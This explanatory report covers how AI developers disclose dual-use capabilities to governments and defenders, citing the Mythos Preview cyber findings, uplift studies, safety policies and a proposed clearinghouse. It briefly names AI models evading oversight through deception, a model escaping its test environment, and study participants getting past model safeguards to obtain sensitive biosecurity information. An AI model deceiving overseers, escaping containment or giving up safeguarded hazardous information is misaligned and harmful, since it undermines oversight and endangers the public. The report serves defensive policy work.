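# How AI developers should flag misuse potential to policymakers and security experts

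## What dual-use AI research is, and who can be told about it

Dual-use AI research produces results that can be used to protect people or to cause serious harm. A model that finds security flaws in software can help people repair that software or break into it, and a model that designs proteins could contribute to a vaccine or a toxin. Developers are usually the first to learn of such an ability, often while testing a model, and then have to decide whom to tell, how much to say and when. Much of what they do now follows a practice that computer security researchers developed for reporting software flaws, long before AI systems could find many of them.

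In the spring of 2026 the AI company Anthropic faced this decision on an unusual scale. Within about a month of testing, its unreleased general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of apparently serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The count relies largely on the model's own severity ratings, though outside experts who checked 198 of its reports gave exactly the same rating in 89% of cases. The ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning, without anyone training the model for this work. It also grew quickly. The company's previous model had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice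 in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

A developer in this position can tell no one, tell a government, tell the people who can fix the flaws, or publish. Telling no one leaves every flaw in place for the next finder, who may be a criminal with a similar model, while publishing gives attackers the details before anyone has written a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company combined several of these options. Anthropic reported flaws to the software's maintainers, gave the model to eleven outside partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and to more than 40 other organisations, held talks with US officials, and kept the model off general sale. It also published its findings, but gave details only of flaws that already had a patch. For some of the others it posted cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints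 of a document that reveal nothing of its contents but let anyone check later that the document existed. In October 2026 the company widened its access programme for security professionals to three tiers. This is a form of staged release, in which trusted users get a model or result first.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

In export control, "dual-use" means useful for both civilian and military purposes. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the European think tank CFG, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their controls on arms and sensitive goods. The definition fits general-purpose AI badly. Wassenaar covers software for developing weapons but excludes software that is generally available to the public, and a chatbot that anyone can use might fall into both categories.

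The second meaning is wider and covers anything useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes, whoever the user is. Biologists who write about risky pathogen research use the term in roughly this way, and so do most people who write about AI. A gang that holds a hospital's records to ransom has no military purpose, but developers worry about such a gang using an AI model. In this sense, a dual-use capability is something an AI system can do that can be used both for protection and to cause serious harm. Its misuse potential is a separate matter, which depends on who could get hold of the capability and what they would still lack, such as a laboratory or a way into the target's network.

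Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, supplied the definition that many later texts borrowed. It describes "dual-use foundation models" by their high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and names three kinds of capability:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
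- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically across a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

The list is illustrative, and one item on it, evading oversight, has no obvious protective use, so the term "dual-use" fits the models better than it fits every item. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. American policy writers kept using its terms, but they never became universal. CFG points out that the EU AI Act covers some of the same risks without calling any model dual-use.

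### Flaws, capabilities and incidents

Anthropic had two different things to report in April 2026: a long list of flaws in other people's software, and the fact that a model could now find such flaws. The second calls for a capability report, which is a notice that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has come to harm. A developer makes an incident report about an event, such as a thief using a model to break into a bank, or a model under test getting out of its isolated environment and into a stranger's network. Near misses count as incidents too.

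The distinction between a flaw and a capability matters because someone is responsible for the flawed software and can usually fix it. Once OpenBSD's maintainers had corrected their code and users had installed the correction, it no longer mattered much who else knew about the old bug. A developer can't patch a capability in that way. It can guard the model, train it to refuse certain requests or restrict who uses it, but it is hard to remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one. Carlini and colleagues observe that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Holding back one model also doesn't stop other developers from building models with the same ability, and Anthropic expected the ability to spread before long. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a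 copy, even after a later warning. A capability report mainly gives defenders time to strengthen whatever the capability threatens.

Reports of software flaws and AI capabilities also differ in what they have to contain. A maintainer needs to know where a flaw is to fix it, but the same information helps an attacker. A developer can often warn of a capability, and say how strong it is, without explaining how to use it.

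Some flaws take so long to fix that, for a time, they behave like capabilities. Patching is slow when there are thousands of flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 of them across 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Weaknesses in encryption take even longer to fix. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, by two Google researchers (Babbush and Neven, 2026), estimates that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about one-twentieth as many physical qubits, the machine's basic components, as previously estimated. Encryption that resists quantum attack already exists, but moving to it takes years, and Google's own target is 2029.

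American reporting channels only partly follow the distinction. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that flaws found with AI can go to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the US government opened in July 2026, while ordinary flaw reports still go through an older platform and active incidents through existing incident channels. None of these was built for capability reports, so a developer who wants to make one has to use a testing agreement or a direct contact.

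### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Security researchers spent years arguing over whether to publish the flaws they found. As Babbush and Neven summarise the dispute, the "No Disclosure" side held that publication gives attackers instructions, while the "Full Disclosure" side held that people can protect themselves only from flaws they know about and that publicity pushes companies to fix them. The compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which those who can fix the flaw are told first and the public is told after an agreed delay, called the embargo.

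1. The finder, the person or organisation that first identifies the flaw, confirms that it is real and judges how serious it is. AI has made this step more important, because a model can produce more reports than a volunteer maintainer can read. Anthropic pays outside experts to check reports before it sends them.
2. The finder privately tells the vendor, meaning the company or the maintainers responsible for the software. Some finders hesitate for fear of a lawsuit. CISA's *Engaging Security Researchers* notes that US federal agencies must therefore publish a security contact and promise not to pursue people who research their systems in good faith.
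3. If the vendor does not answer, or the flaw affects many products at once, the finder can bring in a coordinator, which receives reports, sorts them by urgency and passes them on. In the United States this is often CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, working with Carnegie Mellon University. Their shared platform, VINCE, accepts anonymous reports, although CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that anonymity limits the finder's part in the discussion.
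4. The vendor writes and tests a patch while the embargo holds.
5. The vendor, the finder or the coordinator publishes the flaw, ideally together with the patch. Users still have to install it, a job that CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell*, a guide from the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, treats as a separate process.

The usual embargo is 90 days, as Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* notes. For the Mythos findings, Carlini and colleagues promised to release the details within 90 plus 45 days of reporting each flaw. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* instead leaves the company's timelines open-ended by default, on the grounds that the way people find flaws is changing as AI improves. A fixed deadline gives a vendor a reason to hurry, but it helps less when a small project receives fifty valid reports in a week. The deadline can then expose users by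 making flaws public before the project has had time to fix them.

The international standard for vulnerability disclosure is ISO/IEC 29147, last revised in 2018, which covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories. In July 2026, CISA issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies. Both are meant for cases where a vendor has something to patch, which isn't so when a report describes an AI model's capabilities.

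### Who can receive a report

The obvious first contact in the United States is CAISI, a body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models with their developers. The government recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the one on its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers often supplied versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. It can measure a model's capabilities and alert other agencies, but it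 cannot stop a release.

The centre is also weak at present. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, said it had $10 million a year, no permanent director and no recent public reports on the models it tests. Two former officials told the reporter that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. NIST does, however, list a draft guide from the centre on measuring uplift (how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task), with comments open until February 2027.

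The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, gained a formal role in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the agency's director decide which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. Outsiders therefore could not tell what a developer had to submit. In the Federation of American Scientists'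 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch an error.

CISA is better placed to handle software flaws than AI capabilities. It coordinates disclosure and can order civilian federal agencies to patch their systems, but its orders do not generally bind private companies. It also supports Gold Eagle, housed at the Treasury Department (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). Its standing in AI policy is less certain. It had no visible part in the "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026 to coordinate federal dealings with AI firms and others (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

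Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, does similar work to CAISI on roughly eight times the budget, and the two have tested models together. It also depends on developers' cooperation. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has legal powers under the AI Act. The Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, restrict its sale in the EU and, since August 2026, fine its provider. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the office, one of several reporting duties now in law.

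A developer can also warn its competitors, who may be about to build the same capability or may have built it without noticing. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives member companies a way to share such information. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* had argued for a similar arrangement, in which developers tell one another about significant risks and how to reduce them. The forum has no authority over its members and cannot repair anyone's software.

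That leaves the defenders in each sector, who do most of the repair. In software, they are maintainers, cloud companies and the operators of banks, hospitals and power grids. In biology, they include DNA synthesis companies, which can screen orders for dangerous sequences. In encryption, they include the engineers who must replace the old algorithms. Defenders can act without waiting for a government if someone tells them what to prepare for. But there are many of them, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

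### Four positions on what to do first

People who write about disclosure disagree on which of these recipients should come first, and on whether the developer should have the choice. Some want developers to report to a government clearinghouse, which would sort the reports and alert the right defenders. Others want developers to report directly to the defenders who can fix the problem, and to treat government as one defender among many. Advocates of open publication think that secrecy protects users poorly and that outside researchers need the details to check a claim and build defences. Still others want the law to require reports, because they doubt that companies will report bad news voluntarily. These positions can overlap, since a legal duty might name a clearinghouse as the recipient, and publication can follow private notice.

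Much of the disagreement is about facts. How long do withheld details stay secret when other researchers have similar models? Does early notice give defenders anything they can use before attackers catch up? Will a government that receives reports about research go on to control it? Will developers report findings that could delay a product or frighten their customers?

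## How developers find out that a capability can be misused

The large AI companies look for dangerous capabilities by running capability evaluations, which test whether a model's abilities have reached a level of concern. Smaller companies and university groups seldom have a testing programme, and some have discovered by accident that their work could be misused.

### From a threat to a test

An evaluation begins with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI, to do what, and how. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff analyse the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then work out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each path. The result depends heavily on who they assume is using the model. A state weapons laboratory may gain little because it already employs specialists, while a person with no scientific training may be unable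 to follow the model's advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, argues that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Next, the evaluators look for the step that stops this person at present. Often the missing piece is something other than information. Someone who has read about a poison may still lack the materials, the practical skill or a way to avoid the police, and a model that repeats what any library holds removes none of those obstacles. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon, split each imagined attack into stages so that experts could grade the model's help at every one. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and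 nuclear.)

The easiest way to test whether a model removes the obstacle is to have it answer exam questions on its own. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a person could use that knowledge. An uplift study tests this directly. Researchers give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results.

That comparison needs a baseline, and developers choose different ones. Amazon's researchers gave their comparison group ordinary web search. Google measures against a world without generative AI. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* compared what an attacker could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, which people could already use.

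The choice of baseline can decide the result. A comparison with a rival's model shows what one more release adds, which may be very little. But if every developer made this comparison, the help available to an attacker could grow a lot over several years without any single release causing alarm. A fixed baseline, such as the internet of 2023, would reveal that growth, although Anthropic admitted that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

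Finally, the developer decides what result will count as a warning. Gupta and colleagues want researchers to decide this before they collect data, so that they can't explain away an awkward result afterwards. Anthropic moved away from this approach in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the real level of concern. The company's best tests also changed too often for its board to approve each one. Since then, its staff have had to argue that a model is still well short of a threshold. This puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe, but leaves more to their judgement.

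### What uplift studies have measured

For Amazon's study, one of the largest so far, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people, most with a little education in a relevant science, and asked them to plan an imagined attack. One group had only web search. Another used an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to. The researchers would call the uplift "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans.

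Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet the experts judged that between 19% and 69% of the model-assisted plans, depending on the type of weapon, contained expert-level instruction. A developer who judged only the quality of the answers would have warned of misuse in all four fields. Amazon trained the model against the misuse it had found, tightened its filters and tested again with the same criteria. This time the model stayed below the threshold. The study's main weakness, which no ethical researcher could avoid, is that nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

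*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical skill in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The others had the internet but no AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

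The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The participants with AI got further through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and substantial help. A very large effect is unlikely for the models and users in the trial, but the models on sale in late 2026 are far stronger.

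The results were very different for tasks that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had the internet alone on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models also often did better alone than novices using them, so a more skilled user could probably have got more out of them.

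The two biology studies suggest that the need for hands-on laboratory skill was still a real obstacle in 2025, while AI had already made the computer work much easier. Developers can't count on this obstacle lasting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that AI agents have already outperformed the median human expert on tests of laboratory automation.

Few developers can repeat an eight-week trial for each new model. Beam's developer ran a small trial in which novices wrote a plan involving a single dangerous pathogen, and used it as one input to its risk assessment. The trial found no statistically significant difference, but a trial that small can easily miss a real effect, so the result gives little reassurance by itself.

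### When a result leads to a notice

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine developers' policies. When a model crosses one, the company usually adds safeguards or restricts access, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A company that takes these steps does not necessarily also tell a government.

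Google's policy sets conditions for sharing information with governments. A model reaches the critical level for weapons of this kind if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", and so causes "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google also sets an earlier alert threshold, which is a result suggesting that a model may soon reach the critical level. Staff then consult experts and draw up a response, which can include moving the alert threshold if they judge that the model is still far from dangerous. If a model reaches the critical level and "poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", which may include test results and its plans for reducing the risk.

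The promise depends heavily on the word "unmitigated". Under this clause, a company that finds a dangerous ability, adds filters it considers adequate and releases the model need not tell anyone. Amazon would not have had to report its radiological finding, because it dealt with the problem before release. This exemption makes sense if a notice is meant to stop an unsafe product, but less sense if it is meant to warn defenders, who also have to prepare for rivals' models. The company also judges for itself whether its filters are adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, welcomes several of the recent changes but criticises this reliance on internal judgement.

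Anthropic used to make a plainer promise. In the May 2025 version of its policy it undertook to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" whenever a model needed more than the company's standard protections, even if the extra protections worked. The July 2026 version has no such clause, although Anthropic says that it deals with legal duties in separate documents. For chemical and biological weapons the newer version sets two thresholds:

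- The lower one covers systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons of a known kind.
- The higher one covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.

At the higher threshold, but not below it, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share these with policymakers. According to a news item on the investment site Webull, Anthropic stopped short of saying in its August 2026 risk report that its models had reached that level. Such recommendations could help an agency more than a bare notice, but an outsider can check much more easily whether a company has sent a notice than whether it has shared the right advice. Governments can also read the risk reports,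 which Anthropic now publishes every three to six months and in which it discusses whether it has crossed each threshold.

### Why nuclear tests need government help

No company can run some tests alone. To tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerously accurate, a tester has to know the right answer, and much of that knowledge is classified. Handling the answers is also legally risky, because the US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a secret document. An employee who got a weapon design from a model could face legal trouble just for sending it to a colleague to check.

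In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that the agency's staff spent a year probing its Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish work on weapons from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, in a form that Anthropic's team was allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically.

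Checking the classifier was also difficult because the agency could not reveal its secrets and the company would not share its users' conversations. They used invented prompts instead, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, and the agency confirmed which were harmful. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic used it on part of Claude's real traffic and said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

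Here the most useful information went from the government to the developer. Anthropic needed only a description of what to watch for, not the secrets themselves. The company's announcement gives the classifier's scores but not what the agency's staff got out of Claude, so outsiders can't tell how serious the original danger was.

### Researchers who had never asked

Most people who build AI tools for science have no such partner, and many have never written a threat model. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines. In 2021, Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a conference about how such AI could be misused. The researchers had worked in the field for many years, including on Ebola and neurotoxins, but had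 never considered the question. While preparing the talk, they tested whether their own software could be misused. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* describes how this began as a thought experiment and became a computational proof that the software could also propose highly toxic chemicals, none of which the researchers made.

They first told the conference, an audience of scientists and disarmament experts, and in 2022 they published a short article in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The journal's reviewers could see the details of the method, but the researchers left them out of the published article. They recommended a hotline for alerting the authorities to anyone designing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. They also wanted companies to agree on a code of conduct and offer risky models through controlled online access instead of as downloads,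 and universities to teach science students about misuse early. In July 2024, Ekins presented the case in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* at a seminar held by CISA.

Others thought the alarm excessive. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons "unreasonable" and remarked that the world already has enough such weapons. This argument about the baseline has force. Urbina and colleagues did not test whether anyone could make the new compounds, which may well be the harder step, so they showed a capability without measuring any uplift. But they were right that their field was not looking for misuse. They knew of no recent paper on models like theirs that discussed it, and their own software had been just as capable before the invitation arrived.

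AI conferences have tried to make researchers routinely ask whether their work could be misused. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. If reviewers flagged a paper, it went to a separate ethics review. A year later NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected and analysed the 2020 statements in a 2022 paper, and concluded that researchers need clear guidance and better incentives for such a requirement to work.

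Whether the statements prevented any misuse is unknown, because studies of this kind examine what authors wrote and can't show whether anyone changed or held back a project as a result. Authors also write the statements late, when the work is finished and often already online, and the statements go to reviewers and readers, not to anyone who could prepare for the danger. An invitation like the one from Spiez can come earlier, and it brings researchers together with people who know about weapons.

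### Missed dangers and false alarms

The drug researchers missed a danger because they never looked for it. A developer that does look can still miss one if its tests don't bring out everything the model can do. In its review of the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, although it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's abilities. Even a correct test result doesn't help much if the necessary safeguards are missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in safeguards.

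The nuclear classifier made the opposite error. It had produced no false alarms on the invented prompts, but when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations from people who were only discussing those events. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. If Anthropic had passed every flag straight to the authorities, it would have reported people for discussing the news.

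A threshold can also be set too low. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and operate independently. In 2024 the company decided that these abilities, at the level it had chosen, did not justify the stricter safeguards, and it made the threshold a trigger for further tests instead. Such corrections are reasonable while the science is new, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has improved its estimate or chosen a more convenient one, particularly as developers can have reasons to play down or exaggerate a danger.

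Expert judgement is a weak substitute for testing. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) estimated that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. However, they underestimated novices' ability to grow cells. They had expected this to be hard without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

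One trial can't establish that experts usually exaggerate, and experts who overestimated the models of 2025 may underestimate those of 2026. But the trial does give a government or a DNA synthesis company good reason to ask what evidence a developer's warning is based on, because an expert's opinion, a test on a computer and a trial with human participants can lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

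## The case for reporting first to a government clearinghouse

A developer with good evidence of a dangerous capability rarely knows everyone who could defend against it. It may have contacts at the big software companies but none at the firms that run water systems or make DNA. It can't see what its competitors have found, or what intelligence agencies know about people who want to misuse the capability. Supporters of a government clearinghouse want one office to bring this knowledge together and send each warning to those who can act on it.

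*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, published in June 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, sets out a detailed plan for such an office. The institute's researchers interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society for the plan. They modelled it loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and limited it to American companies, law and agencies. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) turned it into a short memo for Congress, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*.

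When the plan was written, Executive Order 14110 still required some developers to report test results to the Commerce Department. That requirement ended with the order in January 2025. The government has since built two parts of the plan, but only for cybersecurity. Gold Eagle takes reports of software flaws, and Executive Order 14409 allows developers to let officials examine a model early. Under the order's Federal Register text, developers can also work with officials to choose which trusted partners should get the model next. No U.S. office is yet responsible for receiving capability reports in every field.

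### From finder to defender

Under the IAPS plan, the finder would send a capability report to the coordinator. The finder might be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester. The coordinator would judge the report's urgency and field, then pass serious reports to a standing working group of agencies, companies and outside experts, led by one agency. The plan tentatively suggests the Department of Health and Human Services as the lead for biological weapons, the Department of Homeland Security for chemical weapons, CISA for cyberattacks and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons. If a capability fitted no agency's work, the coordinator would handle it until an agency took it on. Threats to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council.

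The group would then act before the public heard of the capability. Agencies could test whether other models had it too, and ask DNA synthesis companies to improve their screening. The developer could restrict access to the model, and cloud companies could refuse to run it.

Reporting first to a clearinghouse gives defenders a head start only if few outsiders know that the capability exists, or if those who know can't get a model that has it. A leak or a boastful social media post can reveal the capability. Outsiders can get a model that has it when someone steals the model's weights, when a developer publishes them, or when another company trains an equally good model. If neither condition holds, defenders can still learn from a report what to expect, but they no longer get a head start.

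The interviews led the researchers to four gaps that stood in the way of such a system in 2024:

- The evaluation gap was a lack of reliable tests and of agreement on which results should count as dangerous. Companies often could not run a test written for one model on another. Testing has improved somewhat since. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which the company Scale made with the government's testing centre to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry.
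- The reporting gap came from companies' reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of leaked trade secrets, and from the lack of an obvious office for an independent researcher to contact. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, expects voluntary sharing to become less adequate as openness costs companies more (CNAS (2025) calls the status quo "insufficient").
- The coordination gap lay inside government. The Commerce Department's export bureau received the compulsory reports, but it had neither the task nor the resources to pass them on to other agencies at scale.
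- The defence gap was that no agency clearly owned some of the newer dangers, such as a model that deceives people or acts on its own.

The last gap is still large. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien) collects staff comments on the June 2026 order. In it, Theo Bearman warns that a scheme limited to cyber capabilities could leave the government unaware of biological and chemical ones. Joe O'Brien adds that the scheme should cover models that companies use only internally, which are often their strongest.

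Many of the 66 experts also complained, without prompting, that the definitions of a dual-use capability were too vague. If the law penalized companies for failing to report, a nervous company would report everything, making the few important warnings hard to find. The researchers pointed to the CyberTipline, the American reporting system for child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing its reports. Vague definitions can also make companies report too little, because they can't be sure that legal protections cover what they send.

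The proposed remedy copies a system that CISA uses for software flaws, in which each category corresponds to a course of action for the recipient. Minor flaws are labeled "Track", and the most serious are labeled "Act". An AI version would sort capabilities by the harm they could cause and how easily someone could exploit them. The researchers admit that the labels could still mislead, since one official might call a danger "high" at ten expected deaths and another at a thousand.

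With a clear threshold, the workload looks manageable. Kraprayoon and colleagues budgeted for 15 staff and between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. At the top of that range, each person would handle about 67 reports a year. Anthropic alone disclosed thousands of software flaws in 2026, so a clearinghouse for capabilities would receive far fewer reports than one for flaws, although each would take more expertise to check.

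Several experts also warned that if models improve gradually, small gains could add up to a serious danger without any single test crossing the threshold. The plan starts by flagging large jumps in capability and puts off continuous monitoring until the evidence justifies the cost. Given how quickly models are improving in late 2026, that delay is probably the most outdated part of the plan.

### A cyber capability

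The researchers tested their plan on two imagined cases. The first resembles what happened with Claude Mythos Preview two years later:

1. A leading AI company evaluates a model partway through training and finds that it has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure without human help.
2. The company reports this directly to the coordinator, before releasing the model.
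3. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which leads the cyber group.
4. CISA checks the company's evaluation with its own testers, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile the company tightens security around the model and limits its use.
5. The agencies responsible for each kind of infrastructure work with the company and use the model to find flaws, so that the flaws can get patches. Policymakers require AI developers to protect their models better against theft.
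6. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks American infrastructure, with very little effect.

Anthropic took steps much like the first two and the last part of the fourth, although it spoke to officials without a coordinator and organised its own group of partners. The later steps have proved harder, and most of the flaws it disclosed still had no known patch in early November 2026. Competitors also moved faster than in the story, so a year's head start now seems optimistic. Rosen and Covino noted in *After Mythos*, a memo written soon after Anthropic's announcement, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly already shown similar cyber capabilities. They estimated that China's AI developers were seven to eight months behind the American leaders.

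Gold Eagle offers the best evidence on whether a government office can keep up. The White House (2026) said when it launched the clearinghouse in July 2026 that the office had already begun to receive flaws and rank them by priority. Two weeks later, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, found no official guidance on how a company should take part, how the government would protect what it sent, or how officials would set priorities.

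Experts in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) saw some promise in the clearinghouse. Katie Moussouris, a longtime specialist in disclosure who runs the firm Luta Security, said an office that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected "would convert AI noise into defensive signal". The government also knows more than any company about what foreign hackers are after, so it can tell software makers which flaws to fix first. But Moussouris thought CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that handles the reports, had too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for someone to read them.

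The same shortage could defeat a clearinghouse for capabilities. The plan's budget of $8 million a year covers the coordinator but not the agencies that would have to check and respond to each finding. IAPS did ask Congress to fund the government's AI testing body separately, but that body, now CAISI, is still short of money. An early warning would also do little for hospitals and small utilities with hardly any security staff unless someone pays for the repairs. Jam Kraprayoon notes in the IAPS comments on the June order that giving these organisations a powerful model won't make them secure by itself.

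### A biological capability

In the second case, academic biosecurity researchers test a new version of an AI tool for biological design before its release and discover that it could help someone design dangerous viruses, perhaps including some that DNA synthesis companies' current screening would miss. If the law requires developers to report such findings, the researchers tell the developer, which must tell the coordinator. If no law requires this and the developer does nothing, the researchers can tell the coordinator themselves through a whistleblower channel.

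The coordinator sends the report to the lead agency for biology. That agency checks the finding in a Defense Department laboratory and brings in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies that work on weapons proliferation. They assess what the tool could produce and start to prepare defences.

In the longer response, the agencies may ask the developer to limit the tool to users with a recognised institution and a reasonable purpose. DNA synthesis companies work with researchers on screening that checks for more than resemblance to known pathogens. The government could also press for each design to carry a signed certificate of what the user asked the tool to make, which a DNA company could check before filling an order. The agency that funds emergency medicines could use the tool to improve vaccines.

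The case for a coordinator is stronger here than in the cyber scenario, because nobody can patch human biology and an academic team may never have dealt with the organisations that can respond usefully. In 2021, drug researchers discovered that their software could propose toxic chemicals, and they first reported this at a scientific conference. A coordinating office would have been useful to them.

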